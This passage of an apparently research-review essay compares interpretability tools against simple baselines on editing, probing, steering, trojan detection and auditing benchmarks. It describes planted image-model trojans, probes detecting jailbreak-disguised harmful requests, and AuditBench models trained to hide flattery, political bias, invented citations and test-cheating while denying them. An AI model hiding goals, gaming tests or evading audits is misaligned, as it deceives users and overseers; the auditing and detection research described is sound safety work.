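| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the drop appears on the old lists too, so the new questions cannot be the main cause. In a separate experiment on 3,000 QAEdit questions, Yang and colleagues varied one part of the test at a time. Letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own cut ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8% and fine-tuning's from 100% to 20.2%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. Some of these models had arguably learned the fact, but few people would want to use them.

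The headline figure of 38.5%, which comes from one of the three models, also depends on which methods are averaged. In the realistic test, the methods GRACE and WISE succeeded on only 1.2% and 21.6% of the QAEdit questions. Without them, the average would be 52%. The more important result may be that the usual test ranked some methods in the wrong order. It gave GRACE 98.3% and ROME 95.5%, although ROME succeeded on 58.5% of the questions in the realistic test. A researcher choosing between these two by the usual test would have picked GRACE, even with the edits fixed in advance.

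Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another, as a company might when correcting a model over time. The average success rate fell to about 10% because later edits disrupted earlier ones. This put MEMIT at a disadvantage, since it works best when it makes all its edits together, but no other method reached 30% either.

### A good edit does not prove a good explanation

Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. Edits worked best in the middle layers, the same layers their search had picked out. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact does not predict where an edit will work. They point out that a successful edit in one place does not show that the place was necessary or that an edit elsewhere would have worked less well.

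An SAE could therefore pass the 200-edit test even if its makers had misunderstood what its features mean, because the test checks the tool's control over the model but not the explanation of its features. This might not matter to a company that only wants to correct facts, but it should concern a safety researcher who plans to use the same features to look for deception.

### Who pays for the SAE?

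Casper's worry about an SAE's upfront cost applies to MEND too, on a smaller scale. ROME needs about two seconds per edit, whereas MEND needs about a tenth of a second but takes hours or days to train first. If the training takes ten hours, MEND saves time overall only after about 19,000 edits:

*36,000 seconds / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 19,000*

In a test with 200 edits, MEND would look about 90 times slower than ROME if the team counted MEND's training time, and 20 times faster if it did not. Either figure alone would be misleading.

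The team should report the resources needed to set up each method separately from those needed for each edit, and calculate how many edits it would take for the SAE's total to match fine-tuning's. The plan should say whether the team is training a new SAE or using a public one, such as the Gemma SAEs that Lei and colleagues used. Counting the SAE's entire setup against 200 factual edits would overstate what those edits require if people also use the SAE for other work. Leaving the setup out would bias the comparison against fine-tuning, especially for a developer who has to train a new SAE for every new model.

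### Changes that are not facts

Every CounterFact edit has a subject, a relation and an answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in the MEMIT paper that this format leaves out mathematical and linguistic knowledge, reasoning about space and time, and knowledge of how to do things. An edit also doesn't cover the reverse of its fact. A model edited to complete "Tim Cook is the CEO of" with "Apple" needs a second edit to complete "The CEO of Apple is" with "Tim Cook".

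Most of the changes that matter for safety do not fit this form either, because they involve more than a single fact about a single subject. A developer may want to stop a model from flattering users, remove a hidden goal, disable a backdoor or make the model forget how to produce a dangerous pathogen.

The structure of a CounterFact record could still be useful. For flattery, the requested edit might be to make the model correct a user who confidently makes an arithmetic mistake. The paraphrases would be confident mistakes in history, medicine or law, and the neighbouring prompts would come from users who are right, so the model should still agree with them. A tool that made the model contradict everybody would fail, just as MEND did when it corrupted neighbouring facts.

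Such records are much harder to write and score. A paraphrase of a sentence about Gazi University clearly asks for the same fact, but people may disagree about whether correcting a sum and challenging a medical belief are the same behaviour. The writer of a record about a hidden goal would also have to know the goal already.

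## What happened when tools were run on tasks they had not picked?

Researchers can plant hidden faults and test whether people who haven't been told what they are can find them with a tool. They can also run a tool on hundreds of concepts or datasets, which makes any one lucky choice matter less. In the largest tests of both kinds, SAEs usually did worse than simpler methods. Ordinary probes did well, and so did some tools that only send a model cleverly designed prompts.

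### Twelve planted trojans

A trojan is a flaw that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve in a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They did this by briefly retraining the model on data that included a few doctored examples. There were four trojans of each kind:

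- **Patches.** A small picture pasted into a photograph triggers the flaw. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the model answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** The trigger is a texture applied to the whole photograph. Elephant skin makes the model answer "ice cream".
- **Objects.** The trigger is something that happens to be in the photograph. A fork makes the model answer "cicada".

The team drew the wrong answers at random and chose triggers that most people would recognise. They tested nine feature-synthesis tools, which generate images that push a model towards a given answer. If a tool works, its images for "cicada" should resemble a fork. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

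Guessing would find the trigger 12.5% of the time. The best tools did better, but no tool helped people find it more than half the time on average, and none worked for the styles. Showing people the images from all nine tools together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

These scores are discouraging, especially since the test was easier than finding a real flaw, where no one supplies a list of eight possibilities that includes the right one. But twelve trojans are a small sample, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on them should count against a tool.

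The benchmark also provided the test Casper had wanted for feature visualisation, and the team tried four versions of the technique. Two built their images the same way as Olah's 2017 article, and neither showed convincing evidence of success. Another version, which built images differently and targeted the model's final answer instead of its internal neurons, was among the best tools in the study. A researcher who had tested only one version could have judged the technique a success or a failure, depending on the version.

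The team also tested 16 tools that produce saliency maps. It ran them on images that already contained the trigger, which gave them a large advantage. Most of the tools still struggled to beat a simple program that outlines edges.

Casper was not a neutral examiner, because he had co-invented the best of the seven existing synthesis tools. His team designed the two new tools after seeing that one perform best. The results are most trustworthy for the six tools built by other people, who had no influence over the trojans.

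### What do SAEs add to a set of probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. An ordinary probe predicts the answer from all of a model's activations at one point in the text. Their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

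The team expected ordinary probes to win when they had plenty of good data. They hoped that SAE probes would do better in four harder situations, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns:

- There are few training examples, in the extreme case only two.
- One answer is much rarer than the other.
- Some of the training labels are wrong.
- The test examples differ from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language.

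They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" example than to a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Their main test measures what a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to a toolbox of five ordinary methods. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best on one set of examples, called validation data, and then tests that method on fresh examples. The researcher does this once without SAE probes and once with them. The difference between the two test scores is the gain.

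Suppose the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher, choosing by validation score, would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.01 on the test. Someone who chose after seeing the test scores would switch only when the SAE probe had the higher one, so luck alone would produce an apparent gain. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their test to prevent this version of the winner's curse.

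With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes looked best on up to 40 datasets but still gave no meaningful gain on average.

The toolbox test doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so for the other two situations the team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better when labels were wrong and was often worse on unfamiliar examples. For instance, one SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 on French translations because it hardly responded to the French phrase.

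This is strong evidence about probing. The team used many datasets, which they had collected for other purposes. Some team members had worked on SAEs and had reason to hope for a better result. They also chose the SAEs partly by average test score, which should have helped the SAEs.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a tool look successful. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas an ordinary probe uses only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method for their own SAE probes, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too, and the share fell to 8.7%.

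### Where AxBench got its concepts

Prompting beat every interpretability method when Bhalla and colleagues tried to make models mention ten topics. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Google's Gemma-2-2B and two layers in its Gemma-2-9B.

They sampled the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features, using its descriptions of the SAEs they were about to test. Every concept therefore had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. This favoured SAEs, because someone who starts with their own concept has no guarantee that a matching feature exists, as the missing London boroughs showed.

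In another respect, AxBench put SAEs at a disadvantage. Language models had written the feature labels, and some are wrong, like the coffee label that Bhalla and colleagues found, so an SAE can fail the test because of its label. Wrong labels did not affect most of the rival methods, which learned each concept from examples that a language model had written to match the label. AxBench therefore tests SAEs together with their labels, which is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the labels but may underestimate the features.

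The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, as it was for CounterFact. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to test it. The detection test measured how well a method could identify which texts contained the concept.

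| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
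| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Bad labels seem to explain most of the SAEs' low detection scores. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the SAEs' average score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a program that only counted words scored 0.914, so even the better features gave almost no advantage on this task.

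Choosing features this way did not help with steering. A feature can be good at recognising coffee in a text without making the model write about coffee. The ordinary probe is a more extreme example. It was among the best methods for detection but almost useless for steering.

Wu and colleagues introduced both a benchmark and a method that did well on it, ReFT-r1, as Meng and colleagues did with CounterFact and ROME. ReFT-r1 was the best steering method apart from prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting's advantage over ReFT-r1 is the more convincing result, because Wu and colleagues had nothing to gain from it.

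### Did better features rescue the SAEs?

A natural reply to AxBench is that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed a quick way to find better ones. They turn a feature up while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether words associated with the feature become more likely. This gives the feature an "output score". They discard features with low scores and steer with the rest.

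They tried this on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without discarding features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

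Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but on layer 31 most of it appeared in their rerun before they applied the filter. They suggest that the rerun used different instructions or that the language model judge was inconsistent. Either could also have changed the other methods' scores, which they took from the original paper. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% on layer 20 and 21% on layer 31.

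Each feature in AxBench comes with one concept, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered SAE score is therefore an average over the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. If the filter kept 200 concepts and the SAE averaged 0.546 on those, its average over all 500 would be 0.22, with the other 300 scored as zero. This is why the plan for testing an SAE on 200 edits counts any edit the tool cannot attempt as a failure.

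The filter could still be useful in practice because it needs no examples of the concept. A researcher could check a feature's score before relying on it and use a prompt instead if the score was low. But Arad and colleagues report four thresholds and give no sign that they chose one beforehand. A stronger test would set the threshold first, rerun every method with the same judge, and report results for all 500 concepts.

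Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active mainly on posts with a particular tag. Steering with these features did almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting. They argue that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. That may explain why prompting does better, but it isn't a reason to choose a weaker method.

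Jørgensen and Hansen were more careful about fixing their method first. They tuned their settings on seven forums and one layer of the model, and held out four other forums and another layer for testing. However, they did not fix the concepts in advance. They removed features with low output scores, then kept up to 50 pairs of features and tags that matched well. They therefore showed that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but not that an SAE could handle a list of concepts chosen by someone else.

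Researchers are still working out how to recognise such features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual approach, which picks the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour, does not find the best ones for steering. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, May 2026) gives an example of two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer for the colour of grass to red. Suppressing the other, which turned out to be about the codes that programmers use for colours, had no effect on the answer.

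Goel and colleagues at Anthropic put together ten groups of similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the model, and they asked Claude to guess which one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each candidate influenced. The improvement is modest and comes from a small set that the team assembled themselves, and they present it as preliminary.

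### Newer results under the same name

A result "on AxBench" does not always use AxBench's concepts. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses AxBench's scoring system to test a new steering method on six kinds of educational task, such as remembering, understanding and creating. The method came first on five of the six, in one case by 1.399 to 1.389. The result can't be compared with the scores above because the paper's own team chose the tasks.

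*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) uses the 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. LoRA scored 0.914 and an alternative called a shift adapter scored 0.867. Neither uses an SAE. The study chose each method's learning rate for a concept using only the other 499 concepts, which is a good safeguard against tuning a method to the test.

LoRA had scored about 0.64 on the same model in the original paper. The judge and other details may have changed, so better tuning may not explain the whole difference. But a new SAE method that matched LoRA's old score might not match a well-tuned LoRA.

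### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to find a practical use for SAEs. They wanted a downstream task that other people cared about, that they could measure objectively, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose to detect requests for harmful help, including those disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safety training.

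The researchers trained their probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. They expected ordinary probes to do well on familiar examples, but thought a probe using a few SAE features might do better on new ones.

Instead, an ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used a handful of SAE features did nearly as well on familiar examples but worse on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chats. This helped, but not enough to match the ordinary probe.

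The team is unlikely to have chosen this task to make SAEs look bad. They had trained many of the public SAEs that other researchers use, picked a task they thought would suit SAEs, and made an extra effort to improve them. They had also predicted a better result than they got. But their plan was not a formal preregistration, and one task is not enough to tell how SAEs do on others.

SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data, a use it had not planned to test. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before running the comparison, which probably also helped the ordinary probe. The comparison therefore leaves out this benefit of SAEs, although Kantamneni and colleagues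 found similar flaws in other datasets by checking which texts an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda, one of its members, said that this experiment alone would not have convinced him. Failures on other tasks and known defects in SAEs also influenced him, as did his impression that most of the successes were niche or contrived.

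### Was probing a fair test?

Sam Marks thought that the probing experiments did not test the main claims about SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of those concepts might do no better than an ordinary probe, which can learn a suitable combination directly from labelled examples. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts.

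Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs if a simpler method does it better. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concept.

Both arguments seem right, because they concern different questions. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples should use an ordinary probe. A researcher who wants to know whether an SAE has found the model's concepts learns much less from the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledged being less sure than before that even an ideal SAE should win. Still, the objection would carry more weight if somebody had made it before the results came out, since people can blame almost any failure on the task afterwards.

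Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads descriptions of a probe's features and removes the irrelevant features. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person. This improved performance on unfamiliar examples in two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the gains were much smaller than the drop in performance they were meant to reverse.

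Marks's own best example is the study in which he and his colleagues used SAE features to remove a gender bias. Casper had praised it as realistic debugging. Other researchers later found that just deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones. He still thinks interpretability could be especially useful when nobody can collect data that separate wanted from unwanted behaviour.

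The argument also depends on what counts as interpretability. Ordinary probes, which read a model's internal activations, clearly performed best in these experiments. Marks would not credit this result to interpretability, because someone can use a probe purely as a classifier without understanding anything about the model.

### AuditBench: finding hidden behaviour

Marks and Nanda both liked the idea of testing tools on audits, in which an investigator looks for a behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model. Marks later helped build a large test of this kind, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It uses 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or inventing citations about AI safety.

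The team varied how they trained the models because some training methods leave more obvious traces. They trained half of the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and the other half on invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

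The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 set-ups, so every percentage below comes from 896 runs.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
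|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of text for the model to continue outside a chat | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent reads all the replies. None of the three looks inside the model being tested. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone, so the improvement came from automating the search.

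SAEs and the logit lens, which translates activations into words, provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations, did better, as did steering that encourages the model to confess. Each of these two interpretability tools beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. No tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only the easiest models, they could have accurately reported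 that the interpretability tools helped.

### When a good tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue a text outside a chat, the agent never did.

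A tool could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE found a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

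SAEs did help substantially with one model. The agent discovered the model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that generate prompts. The team had also used this model while developing the tools, which they tuned on 12 of the 56 models. The overall results include those 12, so the scores may be slightly too high. Because the SAEs averaged poorly even with this possible advantage, their poor average is more convincing, but their success on this one model is weaker evidence that they help.

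AuditBench comes closer to a real safety problem than the other tests, because nobody tells the investigator what to look for. But the team added each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself. All the main results also come from one base model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the SAE's clues.

### The results together

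The table includes the tools that did well, along with the one useful result that nobody had planned.

| Task set | Who chose it | Results for tools that use a model's internals | Best baseline or rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve trojans | Casper and colleagues, with the wrong answers drawn at random | The best synthesis tools beat guessing, but people found the trigger less than half the time | Guessing: 12.5% |
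| 113 probing datasets | Kantamneni and colleagues, from datasets collected for other purposes | SAE probes added nothing on average | Five ordinary probing methods, which did better without SAEs |
| AxBench, steering | Wu and colleagues, sampling from the SAEs' own labels | SAE: 0.165; ReFT-r1: 0.543 | Prompting: 0.894 |
| AxBench, detection | The same | **Difference in averages: 0.942; ordinary probe: 0.940**; SAE: 0.695, or 0.917 with labelled examples | Prompting: 0.929 |
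| Harmful requests with new jailbreaks | Smith and colleagues, who expected SAEs to have an advantage | SAE probes did worse on new jailbreaks than on familiar ones | **Ordinary probe: almost perfect** |
| Flaws in the data on harmful requests | Nobody, since it came up during the work | **An SAE feature revealed the question-mark problem** | No direct comparison |
| AuditBench | Sheshadri and colleagues, who tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models | SAEs helped little; **activation oracles beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours** | Chat alone: 35.5%; **automated text continuation: 58.0%** |

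## Who should choose the tasks, and when?

Fixing the tasks in advance stops researchers from dropping the ones their tool fails, but they can still pick tasks they expect it to pass. How much this matters depends on who chooses the tasks, which could be the tool's developers, the designers of a shared benchmark, rivals who want the tool to fail, or people who need a tool that works.

### The authors, before they run the method

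Sam Marks wants interpretability researchers to test their ideas on downstream tasks, and he mainly has in mind tasks they choose themselves. He worries that some interpretability findings are illusory, like the saliency maps that looked convincing on an untrained network, and that others are true but unimportant. If someone discovered that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's internal representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times larger than it should be, the finding would be correct, but nobody could do anything with it.

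A downstream task helps expose both illusory and trivial findings, because an illusory finding should fail when somebody tries to use it and a trivial one should make no difference to the result. Other checks, such as rerunning a method on a random network, catch only the kinds of illusion that researchers have already thought of.

Marks also wants the comparison with other methods to be fair. Suppose a team claims that its tool makes a model more honest, and the tool uses some examples of honest answers. The team should also try telling the model to be honest, showing it the examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning it on them. Marks distinguishes three grades of success:

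1. In a fair fight, the tool beats every rival that has the same data and the same access to the model. The task can be a toy.
2. With no holds barred, it also beats rivals that get around the restrictions, for example by collecting better data.
3. In the wild, it succeeds on a problem that arose by itself, not one that researchers set up.

He asks only for the first, which he thinks provides most of the evidence that a finding is real. He loosely compares the three grades to the top three of Casper's tiers, so winning a fair fight roughly matches a toy demonstration.

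His own main example is the study that removed a gender bias from a small model. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier that could read a short biography and decide whether the person was a nurse or a professor. In their training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do perfectly by detecting gender. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers.
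2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the job.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, train the altered classifier further on the same data.

The original classifier was right 63% of the time on biographies in which both men and women did both jobs. After all four steps it was right 93% of the time, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. The team compared it with one other method, the only reasonable one they could think of that worked under the same restriction.

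*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler method. The researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text, which scored 93.7%. With a different model, they got 92.7% from a probe that read only the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the model does any processing. The task could therefore be done with hardly any use of a language model, and without explaining how one works.

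This comparison has its own weakness, because the 93.7% came from the model's layer 1, whereas SHIFT had used layer 4, where deleting the words gave only 86.5%. If the researchers picked the layer after seeing the scores, word deletion had an advantage that SHIFT did not. But they found that SHIFT also depended heavily on individual words. The original team had switched off 55 features, 10 of which came from the start of the model, where features can represent little more than single tokens. Before any further training, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and job was 76% with all 55 switched off, 72.3% with only those 10, and 58.5% with only the other 45.

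Marks replied that the original experiment had at least shown that SHIFT worked as intended, which is different from showing that it beats the alternatives. He now worries that SHIFT may be a complicated way of deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. To find out, somebody would have to run both methods on a task where deleting words does not work.

Marks has also said that when he chose the project, he was trying to work out "what cool applications were possible even with small amounts of mechanistic insight". This is a sensible way to find a use for a tool, but it means the task suited the tool before the experiment began. Committing to a task in advance stops authors from discarding a failure, but they still know what the tool is good at and may not think of the strongest baseline. If the team had announced the task and asked readers to suggest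 baselines before running SHIFT, somebody might well have proposed deleting the words.

Authors can also commit beforehand to any of Casper's three uses for an interpretation: predicting a network's behaviour, editing the network (as SHIFT does) or replacing it with something simpler. Predictions are probably the easiest to fix in advance. For instance, anyone could have used the three-step explanation of the Mary and John task to write down a prediction for the sentence about Charlie's roller skates before running the model on it.

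In an interview on AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, Casper said that practical applications are also a sign of whether the field is making progress.

### The designers of a benchmark

With a shared benchmark, researchers who propose a new method don't choose the tasks used to test it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built one, *MIB*, for methods that locate a behaviour or a concept inside a language model. They chose two of its four main tasks because researchers had already studied them extensively: the sentences about Mary and John, and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. They chose the other two, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and school science questions from an existing test called ARC, because researchers had hardly studied them. The team warned that researchers who keep studying the same tasks may only get better at a narrow range of problems.

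MIB has two tracks. In the first, a method ranks the connections in a model by their importance to a task. The evaluators keep the top 0.1% as a circuit, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 100%. They set every other connection to the value it would have on an altered input, such as a sentence with different names. For each circuit, they calculate how much of the full model's behaviour it recovers:

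*f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))*

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the altered input. A circuit that behaves just like the full model has an *f* of 1. The evaluators then measure how far *f* is from 1 across all circuit sizes, where *k* is the share of connections kept:

*distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk*

A perfect score is 0. The team also reports a second measure that rewards methods for finding components that help the model. By reporting both, the team doesn't have to settle the kind of dispute that arose over the Mary and John circuit, where the mean error and the mean absolute error could give different results.

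These are the distances for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model in the benchmark:

| Method | Mary and John | Arithmetic | Object colours | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
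| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first three methods estimate the effect of changing each connection without testing each one separately. On this model, all three were almost perfect on the two familiar tasks and clearly worse on the new ones. EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations tied on the familiar tasks, but EAP-IG-inputs did much better on the science questions.

The evidence that researchers had tuned their methods to the familiar tasks is weak. The gap almost disappears in Gemma-2 2B, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.04 on Mary and John, 0.02 on object colours and 0.04 on the easy science questions. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, MIB has 40,000 sentences about Mary and John but only 260 questions about colours, so methods had much less data for the colour task.

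The hardest task in the second track was a familiar one, addition. Methods in this track have to find where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one. To check, the evaluators run the model on 17 + 25, which involves a carry, and replace the features the method picked with their values from 30 + 47, which does not. If those features hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best methods succeeded only 52% of the time on Llama, averaged over its layers, and none did better than chance on Gemma. On the easy science questions, DAS, which learns its directions for the specific variable, averaged 88% at locating the answers in both models. SAE features usually did no better than ordinary neurons.

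Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for carrying. Benchmark designers can therefore introduce their own error by asking every method to look for the algorithm a person would use. They may also have helped develop some of the methods being tested. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average in MIB's first track, and DAS did best in the second. Michael Hanna helped develop EAP-IG-inputs, Atticus Geiger helped develop DAS, and both are among MIB's authors. DAS had an obvious advantage because it learns from the same proposed variable that the test uses. MIB's designers acknowledge this, and there is no sign that they picked tasks to favour either method. But CounterFact's designers were in a similar position, since their own method was also among those tested.

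Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, designed a competition around a question that a developer might ask in practice. Would a model that solves a difficult maths problem still solve it if the details changed? Entrants get an olympiad-level problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change details such as the sides of a triangle and calculate the new answer automatically.

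This is both a downstream task and a prediction test of the kind Casper wanted. Entrants can use a model's weights and activations or only its outputs, so an interpretability method competes with simpler ones. In a preliminary test where guessing would score 50%, a probe scored 58%, and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence scored 69%.

The organisers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 hidden ones for the test. With at least eight models, this gives about 240 hidden cases. A method that is right 69% of the time would have a standard error of 3 points if all these cases were independent, and about 8 points if the cases based on one problem always turned out the same way, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. The organisers also planned to leave out cases that are not clear-cut, which a developer could not do. Every type of model in the hidden test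 also appears in the public data, so the competition tests whether a method works on new problems but not on new models.

Neither project has given the field a common standard. Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it still had no widely accepted benchmarks. They proposed judging methods on five things: whether they credit the right components, how much of a behaviour they explain, whether the findings hold under a new random seed or a rewording, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They recommend that researchers first name the model, the behaviours, the criteria for success and the baselines, before running the method. This is close to fixing the evaluation in advance, but researchers would still choose the behaviours themselves, and the procedure does not include publishing that choice beforehand.

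### A rival or a red team

A rival has no reason to pick easy tasks or weak baselines. Researchers changed what Marks's experiment showed by trying another baseline, deleting gendered words, on the same task. Räuker and colleagues suggested going further and letting an adversary choose the tasks.

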